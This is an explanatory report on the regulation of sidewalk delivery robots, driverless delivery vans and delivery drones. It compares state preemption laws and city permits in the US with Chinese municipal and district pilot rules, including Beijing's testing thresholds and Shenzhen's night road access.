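# How cities and countries regulate sidewalk robots and delivery drones

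## The machines and the laws they fall under

Delivery robots and delivery drones are uncrewed machines that carry meals, groceries and parcels over the last few kilometres to a customer. Large Chinese internet companies and Western start-ups began building them around 2015, and the Covid-19 lockdowns created the first real demand for them. By late 2026 China had tens of thousands of driverless vans, American and European companies ran several thousand small robots on pavements, and one Irish drone company had delivered 300,000 orders.

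Most traffic and aviation codes were written long before sidewalk robots and delivery drones existed. Governments have mostly fitted these machines into the existing categories of pedestrian, bicycle, car and aircraft. The category determines many of the other rules, including which office issues the permit, how fast the machine may go and whom its owner must tell after a crash.

### Three kinds of machine

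A sidewalk robot is a small wheeled machine that delivers goods on pavements and crossings at about walking pace. American laws call it a personal delivery device, or PDD. Starship Technologies, an Estonian-founded company with the best-known fleet, makes a robot that weighs about 35 kg and moves at up to 6 km/h. Daxbot, an Oregon start-up, built one with a range of about 16 km and a similar speed. Most models navigate with some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, which scans the surroundings with lasers to build a three-dimensional map. Lidar used to be too expensive for such a small machine, but The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, reported that a unit now costs under 1,000 yuan (about $140), down from nearly 4,000.

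Sidewalk robots have no arms, so they may need people to press crosswalk buttons for them. Fisher (2026), in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*, followed a robot from the Californian company Serve Robotics through downtown Glendale, next to Los Angeles. At a crossing, it displayed "Push crosswalk button for me?" and went over after somebody did. Staff collect the robots every night and take them back to a depot.

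An unmanned delivery vehicle is a larger driverless cargo vehicle without a cab that uses the roadway or cycle lane. These vehicles are common in China and rare elsewhere. Chinese models hold two to ten cubic metres and carry up to a ton, and the typical size is five to eight cubic metres, according to the industry site CNMRA. China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026) reports that the vans in Qingdao carry one ton at up to 45 km/h and go 200 km on a charge. Europe is at an earlier stage. Robotics & Automation News' *Minimal launches autonomous delivery vehicle built in London* (2026) describes a small electric vehicle for public roads whose makers plan road trials in 2027.

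The van can do far more harm in a collision than the sidewalk robot. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a ton of cargo at 45 km/h carries about 78,000 joules, not counting the van itself, while a 35 kg robot at 6 km/h carries about 49. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says a car has about 3,000 times the energy of one of his robots and concludes that the robots do not pose the same kind of risk. That is fair for collisions, but the Glendale council was worried about couriers' jobs and pedestrian access on crowded pavements, and a robot can block a wheelchair even when it is standing still.

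A delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries goods to a customer. Wing, Google's sister company, uses a standard aircraft that weighs about 5 kg and cruises at around 100 km/h, while Amazon's MK30 weighs over 35 kg and carries little more than 2 kg. Drones steer by satellite positioning and onboard sensors, and many never land at the customer's house. The aircraft that the American delivery platform DoorDash unveiled in September 2026 has six propellers and a winch. *DoorDash Air unveils a drone delivery system* (Popa, 2026) gives the company's own estimates that delivery from restaurant to door takes under five minutes on average and that about 80% of restaurant orders are light and small enough to fly. These estimates come from short distances and limited test periods.

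### One delivery, from order to door

Lin, a fruit wholesaler in the Longhua market in Shenzhen, sends out twenty to thirty loads a day and now gives seven or eight of them to a driverless van. A typical load is a dozen or more crates for a neighbourhood shop about 10 km away. *从配送十几箱水果到三四条轮胎 无人配送车驶入深圳街头日常* (陈, 2026), a report for the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, describes how the deliveries work. Lin orders the van in an app and enters the addresses. When it arrives, he types a code to open the hold, loads the crates and taps a button to send it off. The shopkeeper receives the van's number and a separate code, tracks it on a phone, opens the hold on arrival and sends the empty van away. People do all the lifting, including carrying goods upstairs when needed.

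Road access is permission for a machine to be in a given space, and Lin's van needs it for every street on its route. Meituan, the delivery platform that runs about 200 such vans in Shenzhen, admits that they are still slightly slower than vans with drivers because some roads are closed to them. Right of way determines who must yield when two users of a space meet, for instance when the van turns across a cyclist's path.

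Chinese uses a single word, *luquan* (路权), for both permission to use a road and priority on it, and translations often blur the two. In March 2026 Shenzhen granted unmanned vans night-time *luquan*, which let them drive on streets after dark but gave them no priority over anyone. By August, night routes had grown from 2 to 437, with 172 vans working them, according to *“网约无人车”，来了* (2026), a report by 央视财经, the state broadcaster's finance channel.

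A remote operator monitors or drives a machine from elsewhere. In Shenzhen, a safety operator watches the vans while they run and can switch one to remote manual driving after an accident. Vans from the largest Chinese makers brake and pull over to the kerb when they encounter a problem, and staff step in only when they notice something unusual. How many machines one person may watch is both a legal and a technical question.

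### Why the legal class decides so much

A machine's legal class is the category a statute or regulator puts it in, and it affects where the machine may travel and which safety rules apply. Pennsylvania law classes a personal delivery device (PDD) as a pedestrian, so it travels on the pavement. Beijing's 2021 rules classed small delivery vehicles as non-motor vehicles, the Chinese category that covers bicycles, so they travel in the cycle lane. A larger delivery robot that drives in American traffic is a motor vehicle, subject to federal safety standards written for cars with people inside. The Californian company Nuro therefore had to ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to exempt its low-speed delivery vehicle, which carries no people, from the rules on mirrors and windscreens. The agency agreed in 2020.

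A delivery drone is legally an aircraft. Before DoorDash could run its drone service, it needed a certificate under Part 135 of the federal aviation rules, which also cover charter airlines. It received one in July 2026, the eighth American drone operator to do so, but it still may not fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see them. Without that permission, a company can make little more than short supervised flights. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule called Part 108 to make BVLOS flights routine.

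In 2020 Amazon lobbied state governments to change the legal definition of "vehicle" so that its delivery robots could use sidewalks, The Wire China reported. Robots that counted as vehicles would have been barred from sidewalks, where Amazon had designed them to travel.

Some machines fit no class well. DoorDash's ground robot, Dot, can use roads, cycle lanes and sidewalks at up to 32 km/h, so it may change class during a delivery. A Chinese van carrying a ton of parcels at 45 km/h is not much like a bicycle, but it has no cab, so a code that assumes a driver does not suit it either. 刘 (2026) notes in the Economic Daily report *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* that China still has no unified national or industry standard for the vans' safety engineering, for how they mix with driven vehicles, or for their data interfaces. Companies largely work out the rules in local pilots. Shenzhen has its own category,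 the "functional unmanned vehicle", and since April 2026 has required each one to have an identification code and send its operating data to a government platform.

### Who regulates what

Three levels of government share the work, and they share it differently for each machine. In outline:

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | States define the machine; cities issue permits where state law leaves them room | Cities and districts, through pilot schemes | National traffic law, often with local consent; EU product-safety rules for the machine itself |
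| Unmanned delivery vehicle | NHTSA for vehicle safety; states for driverless operation | Cities grant road access under national traffic law and ministry guidance | EU vehicle approval; national law on driverless traffic |
| Delivery drone | FAA for flight; states and cities mostly for what happens on the ground | The national civil aviation authority; local governments help plan routes and sites | EU rules, which national aviation authorities apply; Britain has its own |

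American arguments over these machines are mainly about preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. In April 2026 Glendale's city council drafted a moratorium on delivery robots, but it had not passed the measure by early May. In a state that has preempted the subject, a city council cannot impose such a moratorium.

China, by contrast, is encouraging local rules. In September 2025 the Ministry of Commerce and other departments issued guidelines that encourage suitable areas to write operating rules for the vans, and areas have done so one by one. Zhong Weiping, who heads the commercial-vehicle committee of a national dealers' association, defended this approach in the Economic Daily. He said that standards mean nothing until somebody has tried the vehicles in real use, so local pilots must come before national rules. Many van companies, however,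 name road access and regulation as their biggest problem. Zhong and the companies can both be right, because every difference between local rules adds costs for a company that wants to operate in 300 cities, while a ministry that standardises early may choose the wrong standards.

Ireland is an example of Europe's difficulty. Manna, which Popa calls Europe's largest drone delivery company, flew its 300,000 orders from Dublin and Cork for more than 120 businesses before stopping in June 2026. Its chief executive, Bobby Healy, said that Ireland had no clear national policy and that the company could not scale without one. EU aviation law already applied there, but it evidently did not settle everything a drone company needs settled. Healy has an interest in the complaint and is building a factory in Oklahoma.

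### How many there are

Chinese figures for unmanned vans differ because they measure different things. The broadest, which CNMRA cites from a trade alliance for low-speed automated driving, is about 42,000 units shipped in 2025, including small wheeled delivery robots as well as vans. For vans alone, *奇瑞长安东风集体入局，无人配送是「真风口」还是「新泡沫」？*, from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, cites a China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing figure of about 27,000 made and sold in 2025. Internet Info Agency (2026) cites an industry white paper's figure of about 22,000 sold.

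Fleet figures count all the vans that exist on a given date, regardless of when they were built. The white paper puts the 2025 fleet at over 30,000, and the federation puts it at nearly 40,000. The best single estimate of the current fleet is the federation's figure of more than 55,000, from its survey for the first half of 2026, though this includes some vans that owners hold but are not using. The Economic Daily calls the figure nearly double that of a year before, which implies about 28,000 in mid-2025, whereas The Wire China reported only "more than 15,000" on the road that July.

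Forecasts are less reliable. The white paper expects 89,000 sales in 2026, but by the federation's numbers the fleet grew by only about 15,000 in the first six months. The fleet is growing because vans cost less than couriers. A courier in a first-tier city costs 7,000 to 9,000 yuan a month, while a van costs about 2,500 a month when its cost is spread over three years.

The vans are spread thinly. Shenzhen had 1,300 registered in mid-2026 and Qingdao roughly 1,150, and both rank among the leading cities.

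The figures for sidewalk robots come from the companies. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) claims more than 3,000 robots and 10 million deliveries as of April, and says that its robots make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* says the company operates in the United States and seven European countries, including Britain, Germany and Finland. Starship does not break down its fleet by country there, but Fierce Sensors' *Freshman trauma* reports that more than 1,200 robots are leaving American university campuses for grocery work in both regions, so Europe can hardly have had more than about 1,800 before the move.

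In the United States, Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 active robots a day in the second quarter of 2026, five times as many as a year earlier but slightly fewer than the 812 of the first quarter. About 500 of its robots worked in Los Angeles, where it served 40 neighbourhoods, up from two in 2023.

Counts like these give the number of machines but little information about their safety. Measuring safety requires data on both incidents and exposure. An incident is a collision, injury, obstruction, crash or near miss involving a machine, although each law sets its own threshold. Exposure is the amount of activity, such as miles, trips or flight hours, and dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. The Wire China found that Chinese media had reported more than a dozen traffic incidents with unmanned vans by late 2025, mostly minor scrapes. In the worst, a van knocked over a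 parked scooter and dragged it along the road. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of kilometres the vans drove.

Operators publish how much their machines operate, but in different units. Serve reports 9,809 hours a day across its fleet, Starship reports 125,000 road crossings a day, and Shenzhen's industry association reports over 40,000 km of night driving in June 2026. Delivery counts are not comparable either. China Daily reported that 432 Shenzhen vans made 1.02 million deliveries in September 2025, about 79 per van per day, which makes sense only if each parcel counts as a delivery. A sidewalk robot usually carries a single order, so a van would look far safer per delivery even if it hit things as often per trip as a robot.

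## Permits for sidewalk robots in the United States

A company that wants to run sidewalk robots in an American city may have to comply with both state and city rules. A state legislature can legalise the robots statewide and limit the fees, fleet caps and conditions that cities may add. Where there is no such statute, the city sets the rules alone. State law usually matters more to a company than any single permit, because it determines whether a city can charge for the robots, cap their number or refuse them.

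### What states let cities do

Virginia was the first state to pass a law allowing delivery robots on sidewalks, at a time when most cities had not yet seen one. Its governor approved the bill on 24 February 2017, according to Starship's *Virginia Passes Pioneering State-Wide Legislation to Allow Personal Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017), and the law took effect on 1 July. The company had helped draft it, TechSpot reported. Wisconsin passed a similar law that June, also with Starship's help, as Fortune (2017) noted.

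The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) allowed delivery robots on sidewalks, shared paths and crosswalks in every locality that did not prohibit them. A locality could close designated sidewalks or crosswalks to the robots by passing an ordinance and putting up signs, and violations carried a penalty of at most $50. The act created no permit, so companies faced no application, fee or fleet cap.

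The first draft of a 2020 Virginia bill would have removed all local power to regulate or prohibit delivery robots, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*. The association negotiated with the bill's sponsor and backers, and localities kept the right to close particular sidewalks and crosswalks to the robots.

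The current law also limits local governments in a way the 2017 act did not. The Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths* bars counties, cities and towns from passing ordinances on the licensing, registration, taxation or insurance of delivery robots, imposing other charges on them, or regulating what they carry. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, robots may also use the side of a slow road where there is no usable sidewalk. A locality may add safety requirements for this use but may not prohibit it.

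A Virginia city can close individual sidewalks or crosswalks to robots, but it cannot make a company apply first, register its machines or pay to use the space. It is doubtful that a city could close all its sidewalks, since another part of the state code authorises robots on any sidewalk in the state. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*, Arlington County's page for residents, attributes the robots' presence there to state law.

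Florida gives sidewalk robots much the same rights as Virginia does but gives its cities much more power over them. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) describes the law as of February. Robots could use sidewalks and crosswalks in any county or municipality, but local governments could adopt regulations for their safe operation. Miami Beach requires companies to register their robots and obtain an operating permit, which a city in Virginia could not lawfully do.

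SB 1220, the bill that the staff were analysing, would have brought Florida's rules closer to Virginia's. Counties and cities could still have regulated robots for safety, but they could not have charged a fee for operating one unless a state statute expressly allowed it. The bill would also have opened cycle lanes and road shoulders to robots. It died on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220*, 2026), though a companion bill, SB 628, became law.

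The failure of SB 1220, a general transport bill, seems to have had little to do with robots. According to Florida TaxWatch (2026), the bill grew from 22 pages to 68 as lawmakers added unrelated provisions, and the House then replaced it with a 116-page amendment that also raised highway speed limits. The Senate refused to agree. Florida's cities came close to losing a source of revenue through one clause of the bill.

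In Tennessee in 2026, as in Virginia in 2020, the opening draft of a bill took away local governments' power to prohibit sidewalk robots, and the final law restored at least some of it. Tennessee law had let a local government prohibit robots if it found this necessary for public safety. Legilist summarises an earlier version of the 2026 bill that removed this power and let localities only regulate robots. The version enacted in March, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1625* (2026), lets localities both regulate and prohibit them, provided they comply with state law. The two cases are weak evidence about other states, but they suggest that cities and counties do better when they take part in negotiations.

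Newer state laws are also allowing robots beyond the sidewalk. Louisiana amended its statute in 2026, and the law now treats a robot like a pedestrian or a cyclist, with exceptions (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest*, 2026). A city that designed its permit around crowded sidewalks may also have to consider cycle lanes.

### The Los Angeles permit, step by step

In California, cities have been writing the rules for sidewalk robots, and Los Angeles has one of the most detailed permits. The city's Department of Transportation (LADOT) issued its *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* in 2021.

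A company starts by choosing neighbourhoods. It must find a community organisation as a partner, identify the residents and groups its robots will affect, and document its contact with the Neighborhood Councils, which are elected advisory bodies, before it deploys anything in their areas. The permit form requires proof of engagement but does not mention consent. In May 2021 the Pacific Palisades Community Council (2021), which represents a wealthy coastal district, had asked the city council's transportation committee to give neighbourhoods the right to opt in or out.

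The company then submits an application with digital maps of the service area, photographs and specifications of each type of robot, a maintenance schedule, proof of tax registration and the name of a contact available at any hour. It must also show that it has insurance and can supply the city's data feed. The department expects to review a complete application in 15 to 20 business days.

The city charges a nonrefundable annual fee of $10,000 for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for 51 or more. The fee per robot therefore rises from $200 for a fleet of 50 to about $392 for a fleet of 51, then falls as the fleet grows further.

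A company may place at most 75 robots in each of three neighbourhoods, for a total of 225. It can add three more neighbourhoods if each scores 5.5 or less on the L.A. Equity Index, where a low score indicates less access to opportunity. That would raise the maximum to 450 and steer some of the growth towards poorer areas.

Once the robots are running, the company must send the department a quarterly log of its outreach and offer customers a survey written by the city. It must also close complaints that residents file through the city's 311 service. If the company neglects the complaints or its engagement plan, the department can shrink the fleet or revoke the permit. The city can also change any term during the pilot, or end the permit at any time without giving a reason. The company then has ten business days to take every robot off the streets.

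On paper, the city holds nearly all the power, but Serve's fleet is hard to reconcile with the form. Fisher reported that Serve's roughly 500 Los Angeles robots work in 40 neighbourhoods, while the form allows at most six. The department may have loosened the limits since 2021, or it may define neighbourhoods as much larger areas than Serve does. Either way, the published cap is a poor guide to how many robots a resident will meet.

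The fee has not kept up either. If those 500 robots all run under one permit at the 2021 rate, Serve pays $40 a year per robot.

In 2023 the Los Angeles City Council gave the city's sidewalk robot pilot a firmer legal basis with an ordinance that authorised the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) to run it and issue permits. In September 2025 councilmember Eunisses Hernandez introduced a motion noting that the city had not reviewed the programme's results or fees since then (Los Angeles City Council, 2025). She wanted LADOT to assess the programme and consider per-trip fees, usage fees and a separate fee scale for advertising. She also wanted it to study whether the robots' data could help the city monitor its infrastructure.

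The transportation committee backed the motion on 22 October, with three votes in favour and two members absent, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025). The motion's preamble mentions pedestrians and disabled access, but the list of things LADOT must report on starts with fees and names neither. Hernandez explained part of her reasoning in LAist's *Delivery bots*. The companies had begun to show film advertisements on the robots, and she wanted to know how much they earned from the advertising and to charge them for it.

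She expected LADOT's report later in 2026, but the department has apparently not published one. In June, the Los Angeles City Council told the Bureau of Engineering to report on whether robot data could help manage the city's assets and save money, according to the council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026). That instruction is the main visible result of the motion after more than a year.

### Tighter permits in San Francisco and Chicago

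San Francisco allows far less. A company applies with San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025), which covers only testing and allows at most three devices. The robots must stay in light-industrial districts and off streets that the city has identified as having many serious injuries. The company must submit a scaled map showing the width of every sidewalk and crossing on the route. The sidewalks must either leave a clear path for pedestrians and disabled people beside the robots and their attending operators or have an effective width of six feet.

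Applicants must also list everything the robots might carry and supply written policies on privacy and labour disputes. The permit is useful for testing prototypes, but its terms make a restaurant delivery business unworkable and in practice come close to banning commercial service.

Chicago chose a temporary pilot. In July 2022, Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed allowing sidewalk robots under the city's Emerging Business Permit, which covers businesses that fit no ordinary licence. According to the Chicago Mayor's Press Office's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), the council first had to amend the city code to define the robots and allow them on sidewalks. The two-year, non-renewable permit would limit the robots to set zones. The city's transport commissioner, Gia Biagi, wanted to find out whether robots could replace car trips without getting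 in pedestrians' way.

Chicago renewed the permit of Coco Robotics, a Californian company that was then the city's only sidewalk robot operator. The permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025 and now runs to May 2027. *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (McDevitt, 2025) reported the ordinance proposing the two-year extension. The licensing department said the company and the city needed more time to test whether the business was viable. The ordinance also proposed letting the robots carry advertisements for other companies, which would give Coco a new source of income during the trial.

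In Chicago, the main limit on sidewalk robots has come from aldermen, each of whom represents one of the city's 50 wards on the council. Some have refused to allow robots in their wards. Residents of the 1st Ward answered a survey on the question. Pacific Palisades wanted a similar exemption in 2021 but did not get it.

Toronto went further than any of these cities in December 2021, when its council barred delivery robots from sidewalks and cycle paths, largely out of concern for disabled people. The ban is easy to understand and enforce, and it protects people who cannot step around an obstacle. It also left Toronto with no experience of its own to draw on if it wanted to reconsider.

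### New local rules in 2026

Several smaller cities considered regulating sidewalk robots in 2026, usually because the robots had already arrived. In Glendale, councilmember Dan Brotman told LAist that the robots "just appeared out of nowhere" and that the company had never contacted the city. He wanted to know whether they made the sidewalks harder to use in a wheelchair, and who was making money from them. Alongside its moratorium, the council asked its staff to draft regulations and fees.

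Long Beach, south of Los Angeles, had a little more warning, since Serve says it notified the city before starting there. The city still had no rules ready, and its staff were preparing recommendations for early summer.

The council of Culver City, another neighbour of Los Angeles, approved a one-year pilot on 10 August 2026 by three votes to none, with two members recused (Martin-Straw, 2026, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*). Companies will work under service agreements, which the city clerk, Alicia Ide, stressed would restrict what data the robots collect and who may receive it. West Hollywood is further along, as its council was considering by December 2025 a move from a pilot to a standing ordinance, with an agreement for each eligible operator (City of West Hollywood, 2025, *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices*).

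Cities in Miami-Dade County, Florida, are debating how to regulate sidewalk robots. Miami Today's *Miami Beach rolling out protocols for delivery robots* (2025) quotes a Miami Beach commissioner who compared idling robots to pavement cafés, because both take up public space. If the comparison holds, their operators should pay for that space too. Coral Gables became the second city in the county to restrict the robots, the Miami Herald reported. Its commission voted 5–0 in June to lower their speed limit and restrict their advertising, and gave Serve six months to comply, according to Coral Gables Magazine's *At Its Only Meeting in June, the City Commission*. Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson, who introduced the ordinance, said the robots stop in front of people but do not back up, which can trap somebody using a wheelchair or a walker.

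Miami-Dade County has since drafted its own rules. Its *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), which was on the county's July agenda, would apply inside the cities as well as in the areas between them. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reported in November that the new rules might limit speed, idling and where robots may go. If the county adopts them, a company in Coral Gables will be subject to three sets of rules.

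### Uniform state rules or local control

The companies' best argument for uniform state rules is that robots may cross city borders during deliveries. Los Angeles County contains 88 cities, and West Hollywood is small enough for a robot to cross its border on an ordinary delivery. Coco and Serve told Culver City's council that they concentrate on trips of under 1.5 miles, so many trips will stay inside one city, but a restaurant near a border has customers on both sides. Coral Gables now wants its robots to go more slowly than those in the city next door. A company can program different speeds for different cities, but it cannot easily build one robot that meets twenty cities' separate rules on brakes, lights or markings.

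Fees are a smaller problem for robot companies than the Florida bill implied. Vignesh Ram, Serve's vice president of policy, told LAist that the company already pays fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and is open to similar arrangements elsewhere. It can afford fees of about $40 a robot. Uncertainty probably costs it more, because it is risky to build a depot under a permit that the city can cancel with ten business days' notice. A cap of three robots is too low to support a business.

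Jonas Pierce of Coco also made a public-interest argument for the robots, telling the Culver City council that it makes no sense to send a two-ton car less than a mile with a one-pound burrito. That is persuasive where the robot replaces a car. Where it replaces a bicycle courier, the saving in traffic and emissions is much smaller, so Chicago's transport department was right to treat the replacement of car trips as something to test.

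The main argument for letting cities regulate sidewalk robots is that sidewalks differ in width and condition from street to street, and a state legislature cannot judge which ones have room for a robot and a wheelchair. Residents also complain to the city when they come across a stuck robot. Companies have had a head start over residents in influencing state lawmakers, since Starship was helping to draft statutes in 2017, when few residents had reason to have an opinion about the robots.

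Cities have been slower to review how they use their existing powers. Los Angeles ran its programme for two years after the 2023 ordinance without reviewing it. Miami Beach's commission tightened its rules in February 2026 and separately approved a survey of the sidewalks, which would have been more useful before the vote. Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* quotes commissioner Bhatt, who promised to return with "actual data points" and photographs of standoffs, near misses and collisions. Local vetoes may also concentrate robots in less wealthy neighbourhoods, because wealthier ones are often better able to organise a refusal.

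Much of the disagreement goes away if each level of government regulates only what it can judge. The state can set statewide rules for how robots brake and identify their owners, since these don't depend on the city. The number of robots a particular street can take and the fee a company should pay to use it depend heavily on the place, so cities can decide those. Florida's law as of February 2026 was fairly close to that division.

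Virginia's cities can still decide which sidewalks robots may use, but without registration they have no easy way to find out how many robots are operating. That is the first thing a city needs to know when deciding whether to close a sidewalk to them. A legislature that worries about cities using fees to keep robots out could cap the fees and still let cities keep a register.

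## Permits for delivery robots in China and Europe

Chinese cities that allow driverless delivery vans generally require a local office to approve each van and give it a code before it can use the streets. The cities can therefore count their vans, which Virginia's cities cannot easily do with their robots. But companies must apply separately in every city where they want to work, and sometimes in every district. In Europe the rules differ by country. Estonia legalised pavement robots with one national law, whereas Britain's robots run by agreement with local councils while ministers prepare a legal basis.

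### Why a van without a cab has no ordinary number plate

China approves each vehicle model before it is allowed on the road, a system known as type approval. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a briefing from the American law firm Sidley, contrasts this with the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own cars. An ordinary Chinese van gets its number plate after its model is approved, but the process is poorly suited to vans without a cab.

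Cities have got round this by not treating the machines as ordinary motor vehicles. Many use the category "functional unmanned vehicle" (功能型无人车), which covers driverless machines built for jobs such as delivery, street cleaning or security patrols. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, defines it as an electric transport device with no cab or driver's seat and with automation of Level 4 or above. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions and needs nobody to take over. The Hangzhou municipal government's *杭州市功能型无人车管理运行指南（1.0版）*, a draft guide to running these vehicles, calls them "wheeled equipment".

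Dongguan, a manufacturing city next to Shenzhen, shows how limited the national legal basis for delivery robot permits is. Its draft rules, *东莞市功能型无人车道路测试与商业应用工作管理办法*, cite the Road Traffic Safety Law as their legal basis. They also borrow from the ministries' 2021 rules on testing automated cars, but list those only as a reference.

Most such local documents rank low in Chinese law. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to national and local rules, they must conform to higher law and generally cannot create licences or penalties. That may be why local offices issue "notices" and "codes" instead of licences. The guide's compiler built it with the help of language models and tells readers to rely on the official texts, but the guide gives article numbers for most of what it describes.

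Jining, a city in Shandong province, had a clause in its car-testing rules that allowed experiments with delivery, cleaning and vending vehicles outside the number-plate system. Three city bureaus deleted it on 28 October 2026. The deletion does not ban the vehicles, but companies can no longer rely on that clause to run them in Jining.

### Beijing's route, from test to paid delivery

Beijing opened public roads to driverless delivery vehicles in 2021. That April the city created a pilot zone where officials could try out new policies. According to the city's plan, *北京市智能网联汽车政策先行区总体实施方案*, the zone covered 225 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a new town in the south-east, as well as Daxing airport and about 143 km of expressway. Zhang (2021) reported in *Beijing Permits Driverless Delivery Vehicles to Use Open Roads in Pilot Area* that the retailer JD.com, Meituan and the van maker Neolix received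 the zone's first vehicle codes on 25 May. Until then the companies had tested only on closed or partly closed sites. The codes gave their vehicles road access, according to China Daily's *Certified driving of unmanned delivery cars* (2021).

Beijing also has citywide trial rules for testing unmanned delivery vehicles and using them commercially, *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*. They treat the vehicles as non-motor vehicles, as the zone did, and keep them in cycle lanes in most circumstances.

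The product requirements annexed to Beijing's measures limit vehicles to 3 m long, 1.1 m wide and 1.7 m high, with a maximum weight of 750 kg and a maximum load of 200 kg. The vans now used in Qingdao are too large to apply under these measures, because their cargo space alone is six cubic metres and a box of the maximum dimensions has a volume of about 5.6 cubic metres.

Before the company can put a vehicle on the road, an accredited testing body must certify that the vehicle meets the product requirements, and its driving must be assessed at a closed test track that the city recognises. The company must also insure each vehicle for at least 3 million yuan (over $400,000), run a platform for remote assistance and name a licensed driver for each vehicle. The driver need not ride in the vehicle but is accountable to the police for its traffic violations.

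The company then applies to the district where it wants to test. If the district approves, it informs a citywide working group, issues a test notice and gives each vehicle a code to display on its body. The notice lists the permitted roads, times and activities, and normally lasts no more than 24 months. During testing the company may not make deliveries or charge for them.

Before a model can do paid work, it must have run for at least 240 hours or 1,000 km in automated mode on the streets where the company wants to deliver, with no traffic violations and no accident for which it bore the main responsibility. The distance option is much easier. At the permitted top speed of 15 km/h, 1,000 km takes about 67 hours, and any vehicle that averages more than 4.2 km/h will reach the distance first. The total is counted across all vehicles of the same model with the same hardware and software, so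 a fleet of ten could apparently share the work and finish in a day or two.

With that record, the company applies to the district again, this time for a commercial demonstration notice, which lets it start charging for deliveries. This notice also lasts up to 24 months and covers only roads where the company's vehicles have already been tested. The measures provide no further stage, so even a company that has delivered for years operates under a temporary demonstration notice.

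A company that holds a notice must apply for approval before changing hardware or software in a way that affects performance, and must suspend its activities while it waits. This is a heavy burden because makers improve these vehicles mainly through software. The company must also report on its operations every quarter, including how often and why automated driving was interrupted. The district must withdraw the notice if a vehicle seriously disrupts traffic, for example by running a red light or driving the wrong way, or shares the blame for an accident that kills or seriously injures somebody. A company that submits false documents loses its notices and cannot apply again for a year.

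Beijing's Autonomous Vehicles Regulation, a municipal law in force since 1 April 2025, covers road operation, safety and liability for automated cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, a law review article by Yu, Zhu and Zheng on the draft regulation, lists restrictions on vehicle access first among the difficulties that lawmakers faced. The practical conditions for delivery vehicles are in the trial measures, which are easier to change than a municipal law.

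### Shenzhen's districts and Qingdao's fleet

As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can adapt some national laws. In 2022, three years before Beijing, it adopted China's first local law on automated cars, which officials call intelligent connected vehicles. It amended the law in 2026. A draft revision of the city's car-testing rules, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, encouraged districts to accept one another's test results.

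For delivery vans, though, two districts wrote their own rules in 2026. Pingshan's rules took effect on 28 May and open all the district's roads to the vans except motorways, urban expressways and any others the government excludes. Longgang's rules took effect on 20 July and limit the vans to approved roads and areas. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that Pingshan's rules also cover driverless street cleaners, while Longgang's do not. City, provincial and national rules override Longgang's where they conflict.

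Pingshan requires the same 240 hours or 1,000 km of testing as Beijing before a first commercial pilot, although its vans may normally go up to 45 km/h. A van at that speed would cover the distance in under 23 hours, so faster vans can qualify with less time on the road, even though they do more damage in a crash. The threshold seems to have come from car testing, since Jining, Jiangmen and the Xinjiang region use the same figures for cars.

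Yantai, a port city next to Qingdao, used the same figures in the rules it brought in on 1 May 2026 but made an allowance for experience elsewhere:

| | Beijing | Pingshan (Shenzhen) | Yantai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vehicles may go | Approved roads, mostly in the cycle lane | All roads except motorways, expressways and excluded roads | Approved roads or areas |
| Testing before paid work | 240 hours or 1,000 km on the roads to be used | 240 hours or 1,000 km in the district | 240 hours or 1,000 km in the area to be used; half that for equipment already approved for commercial use elsewhere |
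| Insurance per vehicle | At least 3 million yuan | At least 3 million yuan | At least 5 million yuan |
| How long it lasts | Each notice normally up to 24 months | Rules run three years from May 2026 | Rules run to April 2028 |

Qingdao, which now has one of China's largest fleets, began admitting low-speed driverless vehicles in March 2024, when its industry, police and transport bureaus jointly issued trial rules for testing and commercial demonstration. According to Qingdao Evening News reporter 陈小川 (2026), the rules cover vehicles with Level 4 automation or higher and a top speed of 45 km/h, used for deliveries, shuttles, mobile shops, cleaning and security.

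That summer the city published a list of 121 roads in eight districts where companies could test automated vehicles, though only certain stretches of some roads were open. Companies had to avoid unsuitable hours, and the traffic police could punish those that did not. A Qingdao newspaper reported that the first 40 parcel vans went out on 1 August 2024 and that each could carry about a thousand parcels a day. By April 2026 陈小川 counted more than 1,200 vans in the city, about a quarter of the 5,000 or more that Shandong province wants by the end of that year.

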